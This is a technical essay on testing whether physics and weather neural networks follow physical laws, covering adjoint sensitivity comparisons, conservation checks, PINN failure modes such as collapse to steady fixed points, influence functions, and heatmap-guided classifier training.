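In a toy atmosphere with one row of grid cells, the wind moves every disturbance one cell east per step, and the disturbance grows by 20% on the way. The transpose of that step moves values one cell west and multiplies them by 1.2. Starting with a 1 in the target cell, six backward steps give $1.2^6\approx 3.0$ in the cell six places to the west and zero everywhere else. One unit of disturbance in that cell would therefore reach the target six steps later as about three units, while disturbances in other cells at the same starting time would have no effect on the target at that step. In a real atmosphere, disturbances also spread and interact, so the result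 is a pattern across many cells.

During training, backpropagation computes how a network's error depends on its weights. With the weights fixed, it can continue back to the inputs through the same multiplications an adjoint performs, and Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) note in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* that this is equivalent to running an adjoint. Sensitivity maps are far easier to get from a network, however. Specialists have to write the adjoint of a physical model, whose cloud and rain schemes are particularly hard to differentiate, whereas Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, obtained their network's maps within minutes on a single processor.

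The claim that network gradients escape the linear assumptions that limit adjoints to a few days seems only partly right. Both methods give first-order derivatives along one forecast, and both become poor guides once a change is large enough to alter the forecast's course. Network gradients do avoid the simplified physics that modellers often substitute before differentiating a physics-based model.

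### Upstream patterns and stray signals

Cyclone Xynthia hit western Europe in February 2010 and killed more than 50 people. In 2014, Doyle and colleagues used the adjoint of COAMPS, a regional physical model, to calculate how sensitive the kinetic energy of the winds over the Bay of Biscay was to the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. Baño-Medina and colleagues calculated the same sensitivity with the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), a global network trained on ERA5.

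The sensitivity maps from the network and the physical adjoint had nearly the same shapes. In both, the winds depended most on moisture in a long, narrow band west of the Azores, inside an atmospheric river, which is a stream of moist air flowing out of the tropics. In the physical adjoint, this sensitivity was concentrated in a filament about 40 km wide. Adding moisture there strengthened the storm, while adding it on either side weakened it, so the storm's strength depended on the contrast between moist and dry air. Temperature sensitivities followed the same band. For the north–south wind, the network also reproduced an S-shaped pattern off Portugal. The network's patterns were coarser, though, and its peak values were generally lower.

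When Baño-Medina and colleagues lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive areas shifted west, as expected in a region where weather travels east. They then changed the starting state in the direction the sensitivities indicated, by amounts typical of observation errors. The forecast kinetic energy rose by up to 70 m²/s² in parts of the region, and reversing the change lowered it by about as much. Making the same change 20° further west, away from the sensitive area, made little or no difference to the forecast, which shows that the network was responding to the location of the change and not simply to an altered input.

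The network's near-surface winds also depended on humidity high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical principle that would connect the two. They suggest that the network learned a spurious correlation. That would be plausible, because humidity at that height often reflects where air has recently risen or sunk, so it could be a marker of the large-scale flow without affecting the storm. The intervention couldn't settle this because it changed every variable at once. Changing only the upper-level humidity, in both the network and the physical model, would test this directly.

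The network also relied heavily on geopotential, which measures the height of a surface of constant pressure. COAMPS can't serve as a reference here, because it calculates geopotential from other variables instead of taking it as an input. In the training data, geopotential and temperature almost determine each other, so a network can use one in place of the other. The $5a-4b$ network in the previous section similarly relied on two temperatures always being equal.

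The study compares the maps for only one storm, Xynthia, which is its most obvious limit. Xynthia was also in the network's training data, but this matters less than it would in a test of forecast skill, because memorising the storm would not by itself make the network's derivatives correct. A more serious problem is that the comparison was only qualitative. The researchers had reason not to compute a score, since the two models started from different data, used different grids, and took different humidity variables (relative in one, specific in the other). But without a score, no result would clearly have counted as a failure. The overall verdict was favourable even though the upper-level signal contradicted known physics.

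Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, judged two other models much less favourably. GraphCast is a neural network from Google DeepMind. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations of large-scale motion conventionally and uses neural networks for smaller-scale processes such as clouds. The researchers compared both with MPAS-A, a physics-based model, in a jet stream at an altitude of about 10 km.

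They first changed the wind at one point and looked at the effect six hours later. In MPAS-A the disturbance had moved downstream. In GraphCast a disturbance also appeared downstream, but a strong one remained at the starting point, even though air at 40 m/s, a moderate speed for a jet stream, travels more than 850 km in six hours. GraphCast had the same flaw in the backward calculation, which had the temperature at one point as its target. Its temperature sensitivities were confined to the target point, while MPAS-A's lay upstream. GraphCast's sensitivities to wind did lie upstream, with roughly the right size and some noise, but its sensitivities to humidity were ten times too strong. NeuralGCM recovered the upstream patterns but had noise at various heights, particularly in temperature. Higgs and colleagues summarise the study's 2026 journal version in the same terms.

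Tian and colleagues tested GraphCast's adjoint by computing one quantity in two ways that should agree, and the results matched to 15 digits. Small real changes to the input also had the effects that the gradients predicted. The gradients were therefore computed correctly, which leaves the network or the reference, MPAS-A's adjoint, as the source of the disagreement. MPAS-A's adjoint omits convection, radiation and other processes too small for its grid, and humidity affects temperature largely through such processes. These omissions could explain part of the tenfold excess. The excess also occurred mostly in very dry air, where a large effect per gram of water may mean a small effect for any realistic change in humidity.

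GraphCast's design may explain why a disturbance stays put in a jet stream, which missing physics explains poorly. The model computes a change and adds it to the current state, so to move a disturbance away, it has to produce a change that cancels the disturbance at its starting point. Real weather is smooth and never contains a spike at one grid point, so training would hardly have taught the network to do this. If this conjecture is right, GraphCast has the same kind of flaw as the $5a-4b$ network, and it appears only when somebody disturbs a single point.

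Although the two studies seem to conflict, they asked different things of different models.

| | Xynthia | Jet stream |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | SFNO | GraphCast, NeuralGCM |
| Target | Average over a box of 5° by 6° | Temperature at one point |
| Lead time | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Reference | COAMPS, including clouds and rain | MPAS-A, large-scale motion only |
| Standard | Similar shapes | Position, smoothness and size |

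A box of that size contains about 500 of SFNO's grid points, and averaging over them suppresses much of the noise that a single-point target would reveal. The studies also had different purposes. Baño-Medina and colleagues asked whether a network had learned roughly where a storm comes from, while Tian and colleagues wanted derivatives accurate enough for data assimilation, the process that corrects a forecast's starting state with new observations. A network could meet the first standard without meeting the second. Both studies found plausible horizontal patterns in the wind and suspicious dependence on humidity at high altitude. But neither tested the other's network, so some of the difference in their results may come from the networks themselves.

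### Checks without a matching adjoint

Few physical models have an adjoint, and models of the whole climate almost never do. Chen and colleagues had no adjoint to compare with CTEFNet, their network that predicts El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 20 months ahead. CTEFNet uses 12 months of data on nine ocean and atmosphere variables to predict sea temperature in a central region of the Pacific. The team averaged the network's sensitivities over 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and offered three kinds of evidence for them.

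The patterns remained when the team left out any of the three strongest events. But a shortcut that a network always uses would appear in every event, so this test can't detect it. The procedure may also hide faults, because the team kept only grid points where the average differed significantly from zero. This filter removes erratic sensitivities of the kind that Tian and colleagues found in GraphCast.

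The second kind of evidence came from changing sea temperature and wind by realistic amounts in three ocean regions. The network's forecasts changed almost exactly as its gradients predicted. This is good evidence that the gradients are faithful to the network, but it does not show whether they match the real ocean. The four convection networks passed the same test, including the ones with badly wrong sensitivities.

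Only the third kind, agreement with known precursors, involves a domain law. About nine months ahead, the forecast depended on warmth in the eastern Pacific and on westerly winds. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which a warmer eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds, letting more warm water flow east. A negative sensitivity to eastern Pacific warmth would have been a clear failure. Cool water in the tropical North Atlantic also favoured El Niño, as earlier research had proposed.

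The test is looser elsewhere because researchers have published pathways to El Niño from the Pacific, Atlantic and Indian Oceans, so an analyst who looks at the map first can find an explanation for many different patterns. Some of those pathways also rest partly on correlations in the same climate records, and a network could learn these correlations without learning their cause. Chen and colleagues accept that the agreement is "consistency with established dynamics rather than direct validation". Failure would be easier to recognise if analysts wrote down the expected regions and signs, and the regions that should have no influence, before seeing the map.

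GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF model, is harder still to match with an adjoint because it learns directly from satellite and weather-station measurements. Its inputs include the microwave radiation satellites receive, not just temperatures and winds on a grid. Laloyaux and colleagues therefore compared its sensitivities with what meteorologists know about particular places. For a 12-hour temperature forecast on Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, the largest sensitivities lay to the west, where the prevailing wind comes from. The sensitivities were small early in training and formed this pattern only later.

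A network that always relied on readings from the west would also pass the Kerguelen test. The remains of Hurricane Martin, which crossed the Atlantic and reached Ireland in November 2022, provide a harder test. To forecast Irish air pressure 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead, GraphDOP relied on satellite readings of water vapour from progressively further west, around the low-pressure systems present at each starting time. Always relying on readings from the west would not be enough to locate these systems. Laloyaux and colleagues conclude that the model moves information much as a physical model does, but call this interpretation arguably speculative.

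They also scored how much each measurement reduced the forecast error $e$. Let $x_a$ be the new observations and $x_b$ the model's earlier forecast of them. The score of observation $i$ is its term in

$$e(x_a)-e(x_b)\approx\sum_i (x_{a,i}-x_{b,i})\cdot\tfrac12\left[\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}(x_b)+\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}(x_a)\right]$$

The score that measures how much each observation changed the forecast error is integrated gradients with the earlier forecast as the baseline. It approximates the average gradient along the path using only the gradients at the two ends. Weather centres used this score for years before machine-learning researchers proposed integrated gradients. For the weather model GraphDOP, most kinds of measurement reduced the error, but two satellite channels that mix signals from the ground and the air increased it.

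An accurate measurement that the model uses correctly can still get a harmful score if the forecast has an unrelated bias. GraphDOP's forecasts are a few tenths of a degree too cold over northern Canada. An accurate reading that is colder than the model expected makes the forecast even colder, so it tends to get a harmful score. Treating these scores as a check against physical laws would wrongly attribute the error to the thermometer or to the network's use of its reading.

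### Correcting one variable and watching the others

Data assimilation depends on a model's ability to spread corrections from measured variables to unmeasured ones. A workshop presentation from ECMWF describes a 2025 experiment in which Slivinski and colleagues used several neural models in an assimilation system that received only surface-pressure readings. After two to four weeks, the forecasts became numerically unstable or badly wrong.

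Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested this ability directly. They based the test on a 1969 conjecture by Jule Charney and colleagues that a record of past temperatures is enough to infer the winds. The physical reasoning is that warm air takes up more room than cold air, so in hydrostatic balance a warm column is thicker and its upper pressure surfaces are higher. Height differences between neighbouring columns push air sideways. Away from the equator, the Earth's rotation deflects the moving air until it flows along the pressure contours, a state called geostrophic balance.

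The team ran four neural models freely for 30 days, by which time the forecasts had diverged widely from the real weather. For another 30 days, they replaced the models' temperatures with reanalysis values every six hours and changed nothing else. They then compared errors in the other variables with those of an uncorrected run. The table shows the change in error at about 5.5 km altitude.

| Model | East–west wind, 2°N | East–west wind, 60°N | Geopotential, four latitudes from 2°N to 60°N |
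|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 52% lower | 33% lower | 66 to 82% lower |
| Prithvi WxC | 31% lower | 44 to 52% lower | 41 to 68% lower |
| FourCastNet V2 | 6% lower | 26% lower | 19 to 40% lower |
| GraphCast | 8.5% higher | 15% lower | 5% lower to 162% higher |

FourCastNet V2 uses the same SFNO design as the network in the Xynthia study, so the table compares that design with GraphCast on the same test. SFNO did better, which suggests that the two adjoint studies differed partly because they used different networks, not only because they applied different standards.

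GraphCast's poor result for geopotential is more informative than its result for tropical wind because the law behind it is stronger. Hydrostatic balance holds at every latitude, whereas the link from temperature to wind near the equator is disputed. Charney's team could recover tropical winds only when temperature errors were below about 0.25°C, and a study in 2000 found that the errors had to be unrealistically small. Diggikar and colleagues take the success of Aurora and Prithvi WxC near the equator as confirmation of Charney's conjecture.

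A forecast with no skill but realistic variability has an error $\sqrt2$ times that of a forecast that always gives the long-term average. A network could therefore cut its error by 29% just by drifting towards the average, without inferring anything from the corrected temperatures. Aurora's 52% reduction is well above this threshold, but Prithvi WxC's 31% is only slightly above it. (The threshold is lower if the uncorrected forecast was already too smooth.) Adding errors of 0.7 to 2°C to the inserted temperatures reduced Prithvi WxC's improvement near the equator only from 31% to about 27%. The physical models needed much more accurate temperatures there, so the network may be inferring tropical winds from broad statistical patterns instead of the physical adjustment.

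Failures are also ambiguous, because combining correct temperatures with wrong winds creates a state that no network saw in training, and a network may respond badly just because the state is unfamiliar. Replacing GraphCast's temperatures at all 37 of its levels drove winds near the South Pole to almost 1,900 m/s. Leaving out the top 11 levels prevented this, and the table uses that version. GraphCast's uncorrected forecast was also deteriorating quickly, and each model was run only once, from one starting date. Still, this test can reveal a fault that El Niño-style evidence cannot, because it checks a network's response to an intervention against the real atmosphere rather than against the network's own gradients.

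### Checking the forecast itself

An analyst can also ignore the inputs and ask whether a forecast is physically possible. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, did this for ten-day forecasts started on every day of 2020. One of their checks uses geostrophic balance, which fixes the east–west wind from the slope of the geopotential $\Phi$:

$$u_g=-\frac{1}{fR}\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \varphi}$$

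Here $\varphi$ is latitude, $R$ is the Earth's radius and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. A similar formula gives the north–south wind. Real winds depart somewhat from this balance, so the check measures how much further a forecast departs from it than ERA5 does. By day ten, the excess was 2 m/s for GraphCast and 29 m/s for a network called FuXi, whose winds no longer matched its pressures.

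Conservation laws provide other checks. Relative to ERA5, GraphCast's atmosphere gained 0.18% of its water per day over ten days, while the atmosphere in Pangu-Weather, another network, lost 0.27% per day. NeuralGCM's change was close to zero. NeuralGCM also conserved dry air almost perfectly, but Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated the dry air from ERA5's surface pressure, so this result came mostly from ERA5.

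Very close agreement with a physical law can indicate a problem with a forecast. The neural forecasts came closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5 did, apparently because they had lost fine detail. In GraphCast's wind forecasts, the smallest features with a realistic amount of energy were about 320 km across after 12 hours and more than 1,100 km across after ten days. A blurred forecast has few sharp features that could violate the balance, so a check that favoured the smallest violation would favour blurring.

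Output checks and sensitivity checks can give opposite results for the same model. GraphCast's winds were as well balanced as ERA5's after 12 hours, but Tian and colleagues found unphysical sensitivities in the model after only six. NeuralGCM did well on most output checks but had noisy derivatives. This can happen because realistic output doesn't guarantee a realistic response to small changes. A hypothetical forecaster could search an archive for the day most like today and return the weather that followed. Its forecasts would satisfy every balance because they are real weather, but a small change in today's weather would usually not affect them at all. A model can also have the right derivatives and the wrong output. If an otherwise correct network adds the same small amount of water at every step, its derivatives are exactly right, because a constant doesn't alter them, but its atmosphere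 gets steadily wetter.

Conservation can also provide a sensitivity check that needs no physical adjoint. Adding one kilogram of dry air anywhere should add exactly one kilogram to the global total at every later time, so the derivative of the total with respect to the added mass should be 1 for every starting location. A network that always pulled the total back to the average in its training data would show no drift and would pass the output check, but its derivative would be close to 0.

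## Networks trained to obey the law or to give approved explanations

The convection and weather networks learned from data alone, so adjoints and conservation laws could serve as independent tests of them. Some developers instead train a network to obey a law or give an approved explanation. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained to reduce its violations of a differential equation, and some image classifiers are trained to produce heatmaps that match an expert's outline. This can improve a model, but it also makes a passed check weaker evidence that the model's reasons are right, because the training favours a pass either way.

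### What a PINN minimises

Unlike a weather network, a PINN usually takes only coordinates, such as a position and a time, and returns the solution at that point. For a flowing fluid, it might return two velocity components and a pressure. Training therefore solves one problem, and the network generally has to be retrained for a different starting state.

Let $\mathcal N[u]=0$ be the differential equation and $\mathcal B[u]=0$ its boundary and starting conditions. If the network's output $\phi$ takes the place of the true solution $u$, the left-hand sides are no longer exactly zero, and what remains is the residual. Naujoks, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *PINNfluence*, write the loss as

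$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N_{\text{pde}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{pde}}}\big|\mathcal N[\phi(x_i;\theta)]\big|^2+\frac{1}{N_{\text{bc}}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{bc}}}\big|\mathcal B[\phi(x_j;\theta)]\big|^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The points $x_i$ and $x_j$ are *collocation points*, the places where training evaluates the equation and the conditions. They are often just random coordinates. Nobody has to measure anything at them, because the target is always a residual of zero. Many versions also weight the terms differently or add a term for measured data.

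Computing the residual at new points is still a fair test of whether the network satisfies the equation between its training points, but it cannot show that the network has found the right solution.

### A small residual and the wrong flow

Most equations have many solutions, and some are much easier to learn than the one somebody wants. For example, $du/dt=u(1-u)$ describes growth towards a limit of 1. If $u$ starts at 0.01, the true solution passes 0.99 by $t=10$. The constant $u=0$ also satisfies the equation exactly, so its only loss comes from missing the starting value by 0.01, which is 0.0001 after squaring. A network that reproduced the growth with a typical residual of 0.02 would have a higher loss, 0.0004, even though the constant is wrong by almost 1 at $t=10$.

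A fixed point is a state that a system never leaves by itself, such as $u=0$. In *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022) found that fixed points shape local minima in the loss. When the system starts close to a fixed point or the simulation is long, such a minimum can have a lower loss than the minimum for the desired solution.

The standard example is a cylinder standing in a stream. The Reynolds number, Re, is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the fluid. The wake behind the cylinder is steady at Re = 20, but at Re = 100 vortices break away from alternate sides, which is called vortex shedding. A steady, symmetric flow still solves the equations at Re = 100, but it is unstable, so the slightest disturbance grows until the vortices appear. Rounding errors are enough to start this in a conventional simulation, as Chuang and Barba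 point out in *Experience report of physics-informed neural networks in fluid simulations* (2022). Their PINN never produced vortices at Re = 200. In *Predictive Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Vortex Shedding* (2023), they also gave a PINN simulated data from about three full shedding periods, but it could not sustain the shedding without a continuing supply of data.

Delcey, Regan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-free continuous-time physics-informed neural networks for vortex shedding* that the steady flow makes the residuals zero and meets the boundary conditions at every instant, so only the initial-condition term in the loss penalizes it.

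Shah (2026), in *Complementary, Not Cumulative*, used the same training recipe on both kinds of flow. At Re = 20 the PINN's errors were below 3%. At Re = 100 they were 68% for the velocity along the channel, 86% for the velocity across it and 118% for the pressure, where predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%. The network had mostly suppressed the changes over time. Another network, which combined several proposed remedies, collapsed to a nearly constant output. Its physics loss fell to about 0.000004 because every derivative of a constant is zero, but its error for the velocity across the channel was 99.8%.

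Here the network passes the law check but, unlike with a shortcut, its predictions are wrong. Anyone with a reference solution would notice the errors, so the danger is greatest for people who use a PINN because they have no reference solution.

A small but nonzero residual can accompany a large error. The equation $u''=u$, with starting value 1 and starting slope −1, has the solution $e^{-t}$. The function $e^{-t}+0.001(\cosh t-1)$ meets both starting conditions and has a residual of 0.001 everywhere. At $t=10$ it is about 11, while the true value is 0.00005. In *Building Trust in PINNs*, Krasowski, Klausen and colleagues (2026) map the error without knowing the true solution. For linear equations, the error obeys the same equation as the solution, with the residual as its source, so they solve that equation on a grid with a conventional method. In the example, this would mean solving $e''=e+0.001$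 with starting value and slope both zero, which gives an error of about 11 at $t=10$.

A network can also have a large residual when its values are almost right. Koyamada (2026), in *A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks*, fitted small networks to the values of simple functions and then compared their second derivatives with the true ones. For $e^x$ between −2 and 2, one network had a typical error of 0.005 in its values and 0.85 in its second derivative. Near the right-hand end, where the true second derivative is about 7, the error reached 6.9. More training points did not reliably help. Since $e^x$ satisfies $u''=u$, this network would fail a residual check based on that equation badly.

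Koyamada suggests that inaccurate derivatives may explain why some PINNs with small residuals distort physical structures such as streamlines. The experiment does not test this, because its networks were not trained on an equation. PINN training directly penalizes derivative errors at the collocation points.

### Getting the past right before the future

In a physical process, each state depends on earlier ones, but ordinary PINN training works on all times at once. *CI-PINN* (2026) explains that training can therefore reduce the residuals at late times before the network has the early states right. A small residual at late times means only that the network is following some solution of the equation, which may be the wrong one. In the growth example, a curve that rises three time units too late still satisfies the equation exactly.

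Wang, Sankaran and Perdikaris proposed a remedy in 2022, which they call causal weighting. It divides time into slices and gives a slice little weight until the residuals of all earlier slices are small. *PINNs for Solving Unsteady Maxwell's Equations* (2025) writes the weights as

$$w_i=\exp\!\Big(-\epsilon\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}\mathcal L(t_k,\theta)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal L(t_k,\theta)$ is the residual loss at time $t_k$. Suppose $\epsilon=1$ and the first two slices have losses of 3 and 1. The second slice gets a weight of 0.05 and the third 0.02, so training hardly touches them yet. Once both losses have fallen to 0.01, the third slice's weight is 0.98. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the rule stricter. (The 2025 paper describes the effect of $\epsilon$ the other way round, which its own formula contradicts.)

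The formula does not prevent the network from settling on a fixed point. With $u=0$, every slice has zero residual, so every weight is 1 from the beginning. *CI-PINN* treats the starting condition as the first slice, which should help. In the growth example, however, the starting condition's loss of 0.0001 would barely lower the later weights unless $\epsilon$ were in the thousands.

Shah tested causal weighting on the cylinder at Re = 100. No single technique was enough to make the network succeed when trained on the equations alone, so every network in the table also received 1% of the reference data. "Sine activations" replace the network's usual activation functions with sine waves, and "Fourier features" turn the input coordinates into waves. Both help a network represent rapid oscillations, which ordinary networks learn late or not at all.

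| Network | Error, velocity along channel | Error, velocity across channel | Error, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.8% | 70.5% | 36.1% |
| Causal weighting | 19.2% | 70.5% | 35.4% |
| Sine activations | 19.5% | 70.5% | 35.3% |
| Sine activations and causal weighting | 7.8% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| The same, deeper and trained for longer | 3.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Sine activations, causal weighting and Fourier features | 58.1% | 99.8% | 98.1% |

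Neither causal weighting nor sine activations helped alone here, but together they produced vortices at the right frequency. The networks in the shorter runs had not finished learning, so the table partly compares how fast they learn. The equations did contribute something, since a network trained on the same data without them had an error of 108% for the velocity across the channel.

Delcey and colleagues showed that PINNs of this type can produce vortex shedding without any data, at Re = 100. They enforced the order of time by training a new network for each short window, about 7% of a shedding period, starting from the state in which the previous network ended. They also began with an asymmetric flow, three times as fast above the cylinder's centre line as below it. The shedding frequency and average drag were within 0.5% of those from a conventional simulation. Another 2026 attempt that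 they cite gave a single network a small asymmetric disturbance, and the flow relaxed to the steady wake. The windows, the stronger asymmetry or both may explain the different result.

### Tracing a solution back to its training points

Attribution in the usual sense has little to offer for a PINN, because the inputs are only coordinates. Naujoks and colleagues therefore score the training points. Their tool is the *influence function*, which estimates how a prediction would change if one added a training point and trained the network again. For a training point $x$ and a prediction $f$ at a location $z$, the score is

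$$\mathrm{Inf}(x,z)=-\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x;\theta)$$

The last factor is the direction in which the new point would push the weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts the push into a movement of the weights, which is larger where the loss is flat. The first factor converts this movement into a change in the prediction. For a one-weight model that averages $N$ numbers, adding the number $a$ gives a score of $a$ minus the average. Dividing this score by $N$ estimates the change in the average, and dividing it by $N+1$ gives the exact change.

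The test problem was a steady flow around a cylinder in a channel. Naujoks and colleagues expected predictions to depend mainly on upstream training points, with a large share of the influence coming from the area around the cylinder, which obstructs the flow. They compared a good PINN, trained on 10,000 points, with two faulty ones. One was trained on only 2,000 points and performed badly. The other was trained on 10,000 points, but its equation was missing a term, so it learned the wrong physics.

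| Share of influence | Good | Too few points | Wrong equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream points, on velocity along the channel | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Upstream points, on pressure | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Area around the cylinder, on velocity along the channel | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Area around the cylinder, on pressure | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The upstream share did not separate the good network from the one with too few points, and for pressure it ranked the latter higher. The printed formula counts points further downstream, which contradicts the accompanying explanation. This is presumably a misprint, but if the calculation followed it, high scores would mean the opposite. The share from the cylinder did rank the good network first every time. The map for the network with too few points also showed an oddly influential patch at the upper left boundary, but the map for the wrong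 equation again centred on the cylinder and would have been easy to accept.

With only one network of each kind, nobody can tell whether the difference between 0.23 and 0.18 is large or within the usual variation between training runs. The expectation about upstream points is also only a tendency, since pressure in such a fluid acts in every direction. Naujoks and colleagues allow for this by treating a good score only as the absence of one specific fault.

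A 2026 version of *PINNfluence*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, extends the method to a range of equations, including ones in which the solution changes over time. For these, the obvious law check is that earlier points should influence later predictions and not the reverse. The result went the other way. Poorly trained PINNs "cling to their starting conditions", while good ones draw on the whole problem. Papernotes' *PINNfluence*, an apparently machine-written summary of the paper, gives averages over ten training runs for the share of influence that came from points *later* than the prediction:

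| Equation | Well-trained | Poorly trained |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Burgers | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Drift–diffusion | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Wave | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the figures because it matches the paper's own summary. If the figures are right, the two groups overlap somewhat for the heat equation and are far apart for the wave equation.

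An analyst who applied the rule "causes precede effects" to these maps would have rejected the good networks and accepted the faulty ones. The rule is correct for heat and waves, but the scores describe training, which fits all times together. A collocation point at a late time adjusts weights that the network also uses for early times. The law therefore doesn't match the quantity scored, as when integrated gradients are compared with a plain derivative. The pattern that *PINNfluence* reports can still help diagnose a PINN, but it is a regularity observed in networks, not a law of physics. The faulty networks also had inaccurate solutions, so the experiments do not show whether influence maps would reveal a fault in a PINN whose solution is accurate.

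### Teaching a classifier where to look

Ross and colleagues, who stamped the grey squares on handwritten digits, also trained networks to ignore them. Their 2017 loss is

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{i}\Big(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^{2}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to that class. The second term penalizes any sensitivity to a pixel marked irrelevant in $A_{ni}$, the expert's grid of zeros and ones. The third term keeps the weights small. When the corner was marked irrelevant, the network regained most of the accuracy it had lost on test images whose squares had random shades.

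That accuracy is stronger evidence than a low penalty, because a network could satisfy the penalty and still rely on the square. The training images use only ten shades of grey, one for each digit. A network's output could stay flat around each of these shades and change steeply between them. Its sensitivity to the square would then be zero on every training image, even though it used the shade to identify the digit. The accuracy with random shades shows that Ross and colleagues' network did not do this, at least not to any great extent.

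Schramowski and colleagues applied the method to plant research in 2020. Their networks learned to recognise a fungal leaf disease in images of sugar beet, but heatmaps showed that they were relying on the nutrient gel around the leaf samples. Biologists marked the gel as irrelevant, and after the networks were retrained with a penalty, the heatmaps centred on the leaf. But the penalty directly rewards that shift, so the shift doesn't show that the correction helped. Testing on more images with the same gel wouldn't show it either, and the corrected networks might even score worse on them because they no longer use a cue that works there. A proper test would use images with a different background.

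A more recent method, from *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses a second network to train a classifier's heatmaps. These are class activation maps, which add up the features the classifier detects at each location, weighted by how much each feature counts towards the diagnosis. The second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the heatmaps from masks of the lungs. The classifier then learns to diagnose correctly and to produce heatmaps that the discriminator classifies as masks. The method needs the masks only during training.

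The design has two weaknesses. First, the discriminator receives the map without the corresponding X-ray, so a classifier could pass its test by producing nearly the same lung-shaped map for every patient. Second, each feature combines information from a wide area of the image, so a network could carry information about a printed letter at the edge into a feature located over the lung. The heatmap would then highlight the lung even though the prediction relied on the letter.

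Batchuluun and colleagues report better focus on the lungs and more robust predictions. They measure focus by the share of the heatmap outside the mask, which is close to what they trained on. They measure robustness by how often the diagnosis changes when they rotate the image, a quantity that is not in the loss. But rotation moves the lungs and the background together, so this test cannot show which of them the network uses. The test images came from the same public database as the training images, so the results don't show how well the method would work at a new hospital.

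### Checks that the training has not used

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, passing the check reduced the probability that a model had wrong reasons from 20% to 9%. If developers instead train every model on the check until 95% pass, regardless of their reasons, 190 of the 200 models with wrong reasons pass, and so do 760 of the other 800. The probability that a passing model has wrong reasons is then 190 out of 950, or 20%, the same as before the check.

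The training may also have corrected some models' reasons, as it did with Ross and colleagues' digits, so that fewer than 200 are wrong. Showing this requires evidence other than the explanations the models were trained to give.

The most direct test of a classifier is to change the image, for example by replacing everything outside the lungs with the surroundings from a patient who has another diagnosis, and see whether the prediction stays the same. Batchuluun and colleagues propose a similar protocol, which varies the background and keeps the evidence unchanged. Applying a second attribution formula is a weaker test. Integrated gradients would expose the staircase network, because the path from the baseline crosses the steep parts, but it would not reveal a shortcut that all the formulas miss.

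A PINN can be tested on a consequence of its equations that the loss does not enforce directly. Delcey and colleagues' first version had the right drag and frequency, but its lift jumped between windows, and these jumps made up 53% of the variation in lift. The cause was a constraint that the loss left implicit. The velocity of an incompressible fluid always has zero divergence, so the divergence's rate of change must also be zero, which determines the pressure. The networks had passed only the velocity from one window to the next and left the pressure loosely determined. When the team also passed on the pressure and added the constraint to the loss, the typical jump became 20 times smaller.

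The average drag then provided the independent test that the constraint no longer could. After about ten shedding periods, this average drifted from 1.51 to about 1.6, compared with 1.49 in the conventional simulation.

The steady wake, however, is a true solution of the equations, so it passes any test based on a law derived from them. It conserves mass and momentum, and its energy budget balances. Its instability rules it out. A PINN has no input for the starting state, so nobody can disturb it as Chen and colleagues disturbed the convection networks. But an analyst could take the flow from the PINN, add a small disturbance and let a conventional solver continue from there. At Re = 100 the disturbance would grow into vortices. Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, penalise solutions at unstable fixed points during training. Training succeeded substantially more often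 on their four test systems, but stability is a weaker test of a network trained this way.

Researchers can also look for the law inside a network. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) does this by linking quantities such as mass and damping to particular layers.

A check can lose its independence even if it is not part of the training loss. *Leveraging Influence Functions for Resampling Data in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Naujoks, Krasowski and colleagues, 2025) uses influence scores to choose new collocation points during training. This improves accuracy about as much as the best existing ways of choosing points. It does not reward any particular influence map, but the finished map partly reflects the choice of points, so it is no longer an independent observation. Using a check to choose among finished models reduces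 its independence more. If a check catches 70% of models that work for the wrong reasons and its errors are independent, a team that trains ten such models has a 97% chance that at least one will pass.

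## Whether a network uses the law in its internal computation

Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same sensitivities, integrated gradients and Shapley scores, even if they compute that output differently. Suppose two networks each receive two distances to a moving object, measured a moment apart, and have to predict a quantity proportional to the object's velocity. The first subtracts the distances to get a velocity and then multiplies by a constant. The second multiplies each distance by the constant and then subtracts. Their scores are the same, although only the first network computes a velocity as an intermediate step.

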